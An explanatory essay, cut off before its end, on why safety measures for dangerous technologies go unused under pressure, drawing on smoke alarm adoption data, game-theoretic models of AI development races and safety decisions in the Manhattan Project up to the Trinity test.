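# Whether safety measures for dangerous technologies are used under pressure of schedule, budget, politics and war

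## The difference between a safety measure that works and one that is used

A safety measure is a device, design choice, test, procedure or limit meant to make accidents or misuse less likely or less harmful. Examples include a lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, a trial that a vaccine must pass before sale, and a rule about what an AI company will let its most capable model do. A measure is *feasible* once engineers or scientists have shown that it works at an affordable cost. Whether the people who build and run the technology then use it depends less on engineering than on deadlines, money, superiors and rivals. *Adoption* is the decision of those in charge to require or install a measure. *Compliance* means that people carry it out in practice, including when that is difficult or expensive.

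### Two premises

People often argue that a dangerous technology will be safe enough because researchers have found a way to prevent an accident. This argument is incomplete unless they also show that the people responsible will use the safety measure under pressure from schedules, budgets, politics or war.

1. Measure M, when in use, lowers the risk to an acceptable level.
2. The developers will use M in the conditions they will actually face.
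3. So the risk will be acceptable.

The conclusion needs both premises, and they call for different kinds of evidence. A laboratory test of M, however good, is evidence only about whether M works, not about whether a manager who is three months behind schedule will use it. Evidence for that has to come from how people in the manager's position behave.

If a safety measure removes a share *e* of the risk wherever people use it, and a share *u* of all the risk arises where they use it, then it removes *e* × *u* of the total risk. For example, a measure that prevents 90% of accidents, used where 60% of the risk arises, removes 54% of the total. Raising *e* to 99% would increase that figure to about 59%, while getting everyone to use the original measure would increase it to 90%.

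*Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on how to influence AI developers, contains a thought experiment in which someone finds a trick that reliably makes AI systems do what their developers intend, but adds 10% to the computing power needed for training. Every developer might adopt it, or they might ignore it, or the leading companies might promise to use it once their models look dangerous and then misjudge when that is. The essay also raises the concern that researchers would have to apply such a fix thoroughly every time they ran a large model. Developers might well accept an increase as small as 10%, but the technical description of the trick isn't enough to predict whether they would.

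### From invention to use: the smoke alarm

A safety measure protects people only if it exists, decision-makers know about it, someone orders it, someone installs it, and users keep it working even when that is a burden. Home smoke alarms are cheap and few people oppose them, but some of the protection they could have provided was still lost at every step.

The first home fire detectors, in 1955, responded to heat. Later studies found that heat detectors do not give reliable early warning, while smoke detectors do. According to the Public/Private Fire Safety Council's *Home Smoke Alarms and Other Fire Detection and Alarm Equipment* (2006), inventors produced the first self-contained smoke alarm in 1965. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes American fire standards, published a standard for it in 1967. The main model building codes began requiring alarms between 1973 and 1979,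 and the association's own Life Safety Code did so in 1976, eleven years after the invention. Some of these requirements were already in place when the test series that best compared the competing types came in 1977.

Requiring smoke alarms did not ensure that homes had them. In 1977, 22% of American homes had at least one; half did by 1980 and three-quarters by 1984. Builders did not always follow the rules, even in new houses. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) notes that codes had for many years called for alarms wired to the mains with a battery as backup. Yet among homes under five years old that had alarms, 30% had only battery-powered ones in 2011.

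By 2006 only 4% of homes lacked an alarm, but those homes accounted for 39% of reported fires and nearly half of the deaths. This is why *u* has to count risk rather than users. Alarms may themselves cause part of the gap between 4% and 39%, because people who get an early warning often put the fire out and never report it.

The largest losses came after alarms were installed. The Public/Private Fire Safety Council estimated that another 20% of homes had alarms but none that worked, nearly always because of a dead or missing battery. Of the households that gave a reason for disabling theirs, almost half blamed false or continuous alarms. Cooking is the usual cause, as UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* confirms. When Dallas firefighters revisited homes where their department had installed long-life alarms, 84% of the alarms worked in the second-year group and 22% in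 the tenth-year group.

These lapses show up in the death rates. Ahrens puts the risk of dying in a reported fire 54% lower in homes with working alarms than in homes without them. In homes with battery-powered alarms, working or not, the death rate was only 23% lower than in homes with neither alarms nor sprinklers. In homes with mains-powered alarms, which are harder to disable permanently, it was 63% lower, though those homes are probably newer and differ in other ways. More recent figures from Chatham County's *Fall back, spring into fire safety* have changed little. From 2018 to 2022, 43% of home fire deaths happened where there was no alarm and 16% where the alarm failed.

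Medical researchers have studied the same path from evidence to use. *Reality of evidence-based practice in palliative care* describes an "evidence pipeline" between research and treatment that may leak at any stage. *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, a survey of Indonesian primary care physicians, found that doctors who knew the guideline well did not always adopt or follow it.

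When a safety measure has several steps, small losses at each step multiply. *Effectiveness of dissemination strategies of maternal clinical guidelines* reports a Ugandan study of three precautions against bleeding after childbirth. Staff gave a drug within a minute of the birth in 68% of cases, used controlled traction on the cord in 77%, and delayed clamping it in 62%. They did all three in 34%, which is close to the product of the separate rates. By the same arithmetic, a measure with five steps, each done 90% of the time, would be completed 59% of the time. The losses vary, however. In *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, 76% of respondents reported regularly using a guideline that nobody had actively promoted, compared with 35% adherence in an earlier systematic review, though the Swedish figure is self-reported.

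### Safety cost and the adoption problem

The *safety cost* of a measure is the time, money, performance or freedom of action lost by using it. For the smoke alarm, it is mostly the noise of false alarms during cooking. AI researchers often call this cost the alignment tax, alignment being the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. *Alignment Tax*, by the wiki contributor markovial, defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one, including developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to leave the system unaligned. If alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. markovial expects the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

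In an April 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two responses to the alignment tax, meaning what developers give up to make an AI system aligned. One is to make the relevant companies and governments willing to accept the tax, so that they hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax until developers would accept it anyway, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

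Fire safety officials used building codes and mortgage conditions to require smoke alarms. They also tried to make the alarms less trouble to keep, with less sensitive detectors, buttons that silence an alarm for a while, and ten-year batteries. These changes had mixed results. Eight to ten years after one programme installed alarms with long-life batteries, more than two-thirds of those alarms had ordinary batteries in them.

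Some developers may not adopt a safety measure even when it burdens them little. Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, writes in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, about the "adoption problem", his name for the problem of getting all relevant developers to adopt safe enough practices. In April 2025 he argued that competition can push companies to be safer without ensuring that none of them acts unsafely, and pointed out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He therefore wants minimum practices that bind every developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

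The word "all" matters here because one careless developer of a sufficiently dangerous technology could harm people everywhere, whatever the other developers do, whereas a household without a smoke alarm endangers mainly itself and its neighbours. Minimum rules may also be too weak. A contributor to the online discussion *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* doubts that even the best realistic regulation would produce safe practice, and concludes that a developer's own organisation would have to be considerably better than the rules require.

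### What raises the price

How much people must give up to use a safety measure can change. A *pressure* is a force that increases that sacrifice, and the four that recur are schedule, budget, politics and war.

A two-week test costs two weeks' wages when nobody is waiting. If a launch date or a rival's release falls within those two weeks, the developer may miss the date or release second. Schedule pressure is worst in a *race*, where being first is worth much more than being second. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described an industry in which one of the large AI companies released a new model every couple of months, so a two-month delay could mean missing a whole round of releases.

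Safety teams face budget pressure because they compete with product teams for the same funds, and only the product teams can point to revenue. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

Under political pressure, people who insist on a safety measure can lose favour. An official who delays a project that the head of government has promised risks their career, and a company that urges caution can lose allies in government. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, describes Trump administration officials who were sceptical of or hostile to Anthropic's positions on safety and regulation. Political pressure can also support a measure, most obviously after an accident, when leaving it out becomes the greater risk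 to a career.

War makes every drawback of using a safety measure more serious. Commanders judge a delay by how many people on their own side will die because of it. A device that prevents accidental firing might also prevent firing on command, and in wartime that possibility looks like a defect. Secrecy also keeps many of the people who might have objected out of the decision.

### Two expectations

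People who run or study dangerous industries disagree about whether good safety measures will spread. Some expect them to, because accidents harm the organizations that have them. A company loses customers and faces lawsuits, and an army whose bomb goes off in its own depot loses soldiers and a weapon it needed. On this view, self-interest achieves much of what regulation would. Anthropic has based a strategy on a version of this idea. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a "race to the top", in which a company that combines safety with commercial success leads its rivals to do the same. Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasts this with a "race to the bottom", in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks. The market provides some support for his view. An executive at the software company Salesforce told Fortune that its customers in finance and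 health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought the company's model was more secure.

Others start from the same self-interest but expect it to erode safety measures. A measure takes time or money now, while the accident it guards against may never happen, and much of the harm would fall on other people. Those who skip the measure pull ahead, and their more careful competitors either skip it too or drop out. Game theorists have modeled such races. Amodei has described this pressure at Anthropic, saying that if the company sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

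Safety work can help a company's business and strain it at the same time. In December 2025 Amodei spoke of "synergies" between safety work and what businesses want, but by February 2026 he was saying that the same work added to the strain. The customers in Kahn's account were paying for a model that kept secrets, resisted misuse and followed instructions, all things they would notice themselves. A precaution against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people has no such buyers. Claude, Anthropic's model, was also winning customers largely because it wrote better code, so its sales are weak evidence of a demand for safety.

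The airline industry's experience also casts doubt on the idea that safety sells. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that by the 1930s carriers kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements, and that the industry stopped using the word "safe" in its marketing after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. This history concerns advertising, not how airlines maintain their aircraft, but it suggests that companies cannot easily compete on safety when mentioning it reminds buyers of danger. Whether a safety measure is used then depends largely on how soon the harm would come, whom it would hit, and whether a buyer, commander or inspector could tell that someone had skipped the measure.

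### Reading the historical record

Historical cases can test these expectations, but the record is skewed toward failures. Most detailed accounts of neglected safety measures come from inquiries held after disasters, and no inquiry is held when a launch is delayed and then goes well.

Fire statistics show how badly records can undercount the times a safety measure worked. The American figures cover only fires reported to fire departments, and Ahrens cites a federal survey in which households had dealt with 97% of home fires by themselves. In a 2010 poll, 22% of people whose alarm had sounded said the most recent alarm had warned them of something that could have become a fire. Few of those successes appear in the official count. Similarly, famous accidents can show how organisations come to skip a safety measure, but not how often they do. Estimating the rate requires records that are kept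 whatever the outcome, such as routine inspections, and a deliberate search for cases in which a measure held.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable after it has happened, also distorts how people judge warnings. Someone who disconnects a smoke alarm has probably heard it go off because of cooking or steam; when the same poll asked people why their alarm had sounded, none named a fire. After a fatal fire, though, disconnecting it looks foolish. An inquiry will quote the memo that proved right and pass over the others that reached the same person. Judging a warning fairly means finding out who received it, what else they were being told, and how often similar warnings had come to nothing. It also means giving more weight to documents from before the accident than to memories from after it. None of this excuses a decision-maker who understood the danger and went ahead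 anyway.

Six questions make such different cases comparable.

- What was feasible, and when? Nobody can fairly blame a manager for leaving out a device that engineers finished a year later.
- What did the measure cost, in time, money, performance or freedom of action?
- Who decided? The person who would have paid for the measure is often not the person it would have protected.
- Which pressure acted? Several usually act together, and those involved have reason to name the most respectable one.
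- Could anyone check? Without inspection, compliance rests on the goodwill of the people who bear the cost.
- What happened? The outcome alone is a poor guide to the decision, because people who skip a precaution mostly get away with it. Most houses without a smoke alarm never burn.

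## Why competitors may skip a measure that both would rather use

Two careful, well-informed developers can both skip a safety measure even if each would prefer that both use it. This happens when each does better by skipping it, whatever the other does. An example with invented numbers makes the reasoning exact, and changing one number at a time shows what would lead both to use the measure.

### Two developers and one prize

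Two equally able developers race for a prize worth 1. Losing is worth 0, and so is a disaster. A developer that uses the safety measure never causes a disaster. A developer that skips it works faster and beats one that uses it with probability *q*, but if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability *p*. If both use the measure or both skip it, each wins half the time.

Let *q* be 0.7 and *p* be 0.2. Against a rival that uses the measure, a developer that also uses it expects 0.5. If it skips, it wins 70% of the time and avoids disaster in 80% of those wins, so it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Against a rival that skips, it expects 0.3 if it uses the measure and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it skips. Skipping has the higher expected value in both cases, so both developers skip. Each then expects 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 20%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

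Inspection alone would not help here. A developer that knew its rival was using the measure would still gain 0.06 by skipping it, so an agreement between the two would also need a penalty for breaking it.

Suppose instead that engineers make the measure take less time, so that a developer that skips it beats one that uses it only 55% of the time. Against a rival that uses the measure, skipping is now worth 0.44 and using it is worth 0.5. Against a rival that skips, skipping is worth 0.40 and using it is worth 0.45. Both developers therefore use the measure without any agreement. This can happen even if the measure still causes some delay. With *p* at 0.2, using it is best whatever the rival does as long as *q* is below 0.6.

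The choice also depends on how much each developer values a safe win by the rival. If *q* is again 0.7 but each developer values that win at 0.5 instead of 0, each does best by using the measure when the rival uses it and skipping it when the rival skips it.

| | Use, against a user | Skip, against a user | Use, against a skipper | Skip, against a skipper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Both skip |
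| Cheaper measure | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Both use |
| Rival's safe win worth 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Depends on trust |

With these last numbers, a developer should use the measure if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. Inspectors can now help just by reporting accurately, because a developer that learns its rival is using the measure has no reason to skip it.

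### Enmity, numbers and information

Real developers can choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1 and has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *µ*. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting safety. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus *enmity*, the paper's term for hostility between teams. Enmity is 1 in the original two-developer example and 0.5 in the version that depends on trust.

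If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning and adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

*s* = *µ* / (enmity × number of teams),

with *s* capped at 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. With *µ* and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it rises to 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety.

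The teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, and the cut must be deep if the two are close in capability.

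Neither pattern always holds. At lower enmity, public information can be safer than private information. More teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) also describes ways information can reduce danger. A country that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up, and one that learns it is far behind may drop out. Publishing how capable each developer is can therefore raise or lower the danger. The trust version of the example calls for different information, which is whether each developer is using the safety measure.

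*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the analysis by modelling two rival states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing. Where the model allows several outcomes, the paper reports the least risky one, so its results describe a best case. Even then, greater enmity between the states never lowers the risk and often raises it.

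The state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up. A capable laggard that dreads losing may gamble on a version of the technology that it barely understands. If it catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can then compete just as well with a version it understands better. Slowing a rival down could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how desperate the rival is.

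### When developers spend safety on speed

Lowering the alignment tax solved the problem in the two-developer example partly because the developers had only two options. In practice, they can also build something more powerful. Suppose a system carries a 10% risk of disaster, and a discovery cuts that to 5% but also lets developers build a faster system with a 10% risk. If each developer has to match the other's speed, both may build the faster system, and the risk returns to 10% despite the lower tax. This is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

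Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model of this trade-off, notes that risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of measures such as seat belts. Competition can make the loss much larger. Risk compensation disappears if developers are already building the most powerful system they practically can, because they cannot respond to added safety by going faster. Safety improvements may therefore do the most good among developers who care least about safety, while small improvements may do little among moderately careful ones.

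Making the unprotected product less dangerous can even raise total risk. In the two-developer example, if *q* stays at 0.7 but *p* is 0.45, skipping the measure is so dangerous that each developer does best to use it whatever the rival does, and there is no disaster. If researchers then reduce *p* to 0.2, both developers skip the measure and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%.

Stafford and colleagues found the same reversal in their model. In one of their cases, with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries a risk below about 17%. Just above 17%, the laggard can be willing to hold back. An improvement that lowers the risk from slightly above 17% to slightly below it makes a disaster more likely overall.

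Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely, because its model produces one only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. A partial loss of the benefit is more plausible. Estimating that loss requires considering both how much safer the measure makes what developers build now and what they will build once they have it.

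### Computing limits and promises to slow down

The number of competitors also affects how much of their resources they put into safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, more of that total goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely.

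In the paper's model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part. The two-developer example gives the same result if a disaster costs both developers 3 instead of leaving them with 0. Against a rival that skips the measure, a developer that stays out of the race expects −0.6, because the rival wins and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Racing with the measure is worth −0.12, so the developer expects to lose by racing but to lose more by staying out.

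This critical number also determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may go to safety as well as speed, as the University of Chicago explains, so a limit could increase the risk, whereas with many firms it can reduce it. A regulator would need to know whether the number of firms was above the critical number, which is hard to observe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the rest enough support to pursue both safety and speed.

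According to her university's account, a firm can also benefit from a convincing commitment to go slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. The benefit depends on how much they slow down. In the original two-developer example, a developer that binds itself to use the measure lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to 14%, because its rival still skips it. The committed developer's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3. In the trust version, the same commitment is enough to get both developers to use the measure, because using it is the rival's best reply.

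Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three competing AI labs and found that when one restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly. A rule binding all three has a much larger effect. It lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe during that period from 75% to about 4%. Requiring each lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no common rule on speed, lowers the chance only to 54%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of competition to make the labs race at the speed assumed in the scenario, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race that hard.

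Rivals may be able to trade restraint for something they want. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions both sides prefer to keep such a pact, so nobody has to enforce it.

### What the example leaves out

Developers usually meet their rivals more than once. Suppose that the two developers play the original game repeatedly, that a disaster means losing only that round's prize, and that each uses the measure until the other is caught skipping it, after which both skip it forever. Skipping it first gains a developer 0.06 once and loses it 0.10 in every later round, so using the measure is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 37.5%. This result holds only if each developer can see what the other did and no single win settles the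 contest for good, as it would in a race for a decisive lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the leading firm moves further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high levels keeping pace is the only equilibrium. The two-developer example follows the same pattern even when played once. With *q* at 0.7, both skip the measure if *p* is below about 0.29, both use it if *p* is above 0.4, and in between each does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build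 a larger lead before its rival reacts.

If developers were liable for disasters, a developer whose rival used the measure would do best to use it too once the damages exceeded about 43% of the prize. The damages would have to exceed the whole prize for using the measure to be best whatever the rival did. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

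A developer that skips the measure can lose money through a damaged reputation even if no disaster follows, but only if someone discovers the omission. Using the measure is the best choice in every case only if the expected loss from skipping it exceeds 0.1 of the prize. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the loss on discovery must exceed 0.4 of the prize. Better inspection raises the chance of discovery and so reduces the penalty needed.

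Speed may also be worth less than the example assumes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait too long because each wants to learn from a rival's experience first. In the example, the chance to learn from a rival would lower the value of winning quickly and so weaken the reason to skip the measure.

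Finally, the developers may be wrong about *p*. If they believe it is 0.2 when it is really 0.5, both skip the measure and the chance of disaster is 50%. Had they known the true value, both would have used the measure out of self-interest. A commenter on *AI and the Probability of Conflict* considers this shared, mistaken optimism the real danger of an AI arms race. If only one developer learns the true value, it uses the measure, but its optimistic rival skips it and wins 70% of the time, so the chance of disaster falls only to 35%.

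Even people who know the risk may respond more to their rival than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people played a repeated race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate reward, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback, up to a limit the researchers varied. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the limit was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and tended to do so more when they were behind. The researchers looked for these last two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about disasters that would harm everyone.

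## Safety in the wartime atomic bomb project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany and ended as an effort to finish the war with Japan. General Leslie Groves ran it for the US Army, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the chemical company Du Pont built its plutonium reactors. They accepted some precautions that took time and scarce material, and rejected others that would have required very few resources. One organisation made all these decisions, most of them in wartime, so comparing them helps to show how much of the neglect of safety the war can explain.

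### Distance and spare capacity at Hanford

The Army first planned to make plutonium in Tennessee, near Knoxville. Groves and Du Pont came to fear that a reactor accident there would endanger the city, and early in 1943 they chose Hanford, a thinly populated area on the Columbia River in Washington State. Construction had not begun, so the project lost little time. Much of the burden fell on the farmers and townspeople whom the Army ordered off the land. Hanford's isolation also helped to keep the work secret, so in this case safety and secrecy were both reasons to move.

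Du Pont then had to build a water-cooled reactor far larger than any that existed. According to the Nuclear Museum, the company had no time to build another pilot plant or to test its solutions rigorously. It did add spare capacity, building the reactor with 2,004 channels for uranium fuel instead of the 1,500 designed by the physicist Eugene Wigner's group.

The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, reached power and then slowly shut down. The chain reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons, faster than anyone had expected. The reactor's power rose again as the xenon decayed, then fell once more. The operators overcame the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels. *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, in Physics Today, reports that output held steady once about 1,950 channels were in use. The original 1,500 would therefore not have been enough.

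Nobody had added the extra channels with xenon in mind, and the participants disagreed about why they were added. Babcock of Du Pont, in a memoir published by the Nuclear Museum, recalled telling the company's manufacturing director that the smaller reactor would probably fall short of its design power. The shield blocks were about to leave for Hanford, but Du Pont accepted the delay that the change would cause. Another contributor to Physics Today traced the figure of 1,500 channels to an early shortage of uranium. More was available by the time Du Pont took over, and its engineer George Graves approved the larger number although it needed about 50 tons more than the original allowance of 200. A third explanation is that chemical engineers normally added a third to whatever capacity they calculated. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that some scientists complained that the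 company was too cautious.

Du Pont's extra reactor channels show that a wartime builder could accept delay for the sake of caution. But the channels protected the supply of plutonium, the project's top priority, rather than people, since a reactor that shuts itself down injures nobody.

### Arming the Hiroshima bomb in flight

The Hiroshima bomb worked like a gun, using an explosive charge to fire one piece of uranium into another. If the bomber crashed on take-off with the charge in place, the fire could set off a nuclear explosion on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the Americans were bombing Japan. Take-off crashes were familiar there. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing B-29 Superfortress 44-69841, Sunday 20 May 1945* records a bomber that crashed on take-off and wrecked a parked one.

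Captain William Parsons, the ordnance expert who was to fly with the bomb, watched several such crashes. Nuclear Museum's *Checklist for Loading Charge in Little Boy Aboard Enola Gay* describes his decision to leave the charge out until the plane was airborne. The decision was meant to protect his crew and everyone else on the base, but it required delicate work in a cramped bomb bay, which Parsons would do himself.

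The plutonium bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki three days later did not allow this precaution. Its explosives surrounded the core, and the crew could not assemble them in flight, so the bomber took off with the weapon fully assembled. The same commanders therefore accepted a risk on 9 August that they had avoided on 6 August. Later American weapon designers had to deal with this problem.

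### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how he took this worry to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who became head of the Los Alamos theoretical division. The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air radiated energy away.

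Bethe and others found that the energy losses would far exceed the energy gains. *The Trinity Test*, a history written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that Teller and Emil Konopinski documented these studies in December 1943, 19 months before the first test, and put the safety factor at 60 or more.

LA-602, the report people usually cite, is a later document by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Its date, August 1946, can wrongly suggest that the physicists calculated the risk only after testing the bomb. The most likely reason for the date is that the laboratory was writing up its wartime work while Teller pressed for a hydrogen bomb, which would be far hotter and so raised the question again. LA-602 covers such weapons. It found that energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6 at the most worrying temperatures, but that no bomb then under consideration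 could reach them. Its conclusion, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, was that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely however hot the air became.

This check took a few physicists some time. If the atmosphere had ignited, the people who ordered the test would have died along with everyone else, so no one in the project had a reason to skip the check. Because of secrecy, only insiders could review the result, and some slight doubt remained. James Conant, a senior scientific adviser who watched the first test, briefly thought when he saw the flash that the atmosphere had caught fire.

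### The Trinity test

That test, code-named Trinity, took place in the southern New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. It was a precaution of a kind, because the plutonium bomb was so complicated that its designers did not trust it to work without a test.

#### The date and the weather

President Truman was due to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam in mid-July, and Groves wanted Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to know the test result while he was there. According to the CDC history, Groves asked for 14 July and the test team pressed for the 17th. Oppenheimer told Groves on 7 July that the parts would be ready on the 16th at the earliest. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had picked 18 to 21 July as the best period and 12 to 14 July as the second best. The test was set for the 16th, between the two periods, with thunderstorms in the forecast.

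Rain could wash radioactive dust out of the cloud and concentrate it in one place. On the night of the test, Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the 4:00 a.m. firing by an hour and a half. The rain stopped at four, the wind was blowing in an acceptable direction, and the bomb went off at about 5:29. The weather rule therefore still applied, but the Potsdam conference had reduced the time available for waiting from days to hours.

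#### Forecasts and the limit for evacuation

Until a few weeks before the test, planners regarded fallout as a minor problem, although a rehearsal on 7 May had given them some evidence to the contrary. In the rehearsal they blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive laced with radioactive material. Earlier experiments had suggested that 10% of the radioactivity would stay in the ground near the crater, but only 2% did, and the rest went up with the dust.

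In June the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few colleagues believed them. When James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, took a safety plan to Groves, the general asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the sensational newspaper chain. The National Security Archive (2024), which published the relevant documents, says that Groves approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, intervened. Groves did see some use in radiation records because they could help the Army resist claims for damages.

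The plan required a radiation level at which soldiers would evacuate people. Los Alamos allowed its own workers 0.1 roentgens (R) of gamma radiation a day, or 1.4 R over two weeks. Two days before Trinity, Warren and the head of the Los Alamos medical group, Louis Hempelmann, set the limit for the public at 75 R over two weeks, with a peak of 15 R an hour. The two-week limit was about 54 times the workers' limit, and it applied to people who had not agreed to any exposure and did not know they were at risk. The doctors chose it to prevent radiation sickness. Specialists in their field had not yet given much thought to long-term effects such as cancer, and the limit did not account for radioactive material that people might breathe in or swallow.

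#### What the monitors found

The cloud drifted northeast over ranching country. By 8:49 a.m. monitors had measured 3.3 R an hour in the settlement of Bingham and 6.5 R an hour four miles to the east. The chief monitor sent a courier to say that projected doses had reached 90% of the limit. Readings then fell as the dust settled and dispersed. In a gorge about 20 miles from the explosion, soon known as Hot Canyon, the reading was about 20 R an hour, well over the permitted peak, but the Army's map showed no one living there.

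The map was wrong, and the next day Hempelmann and a colleague found an adobe house about a mile from the highest reading. An elderly couple named Ratliff lived there with their young grandson, and a second family, the Wilsons, lived nearby. The table gives Los Alamos's later estimates of gamma exposure alongside its two limits.

| | Roentgens over two weeks |
|---|---|
| Allowance for a Los Alamos worker | 1.4 |
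| Bingham, outdoors | 15 |
| White Store, outdoors | 19 |
| Wilson ranch | about 35 |
| Ratliff ranch | 47 |
| Limit for evacuating the public | 75 |
| Hot Canyon, outdoors | 100 |

#### Why nobody moved or warned the ranchers

The Army could have evacuated a few ranches near the Trinity test without revealing the bomb. It had about 150 soldiers standing by with vehicles and two days of supplies for 450 people, and it had a press release ready attributing the evacuation to gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump. It dismissed the soldiers at 1 p.m. on the day of the test.

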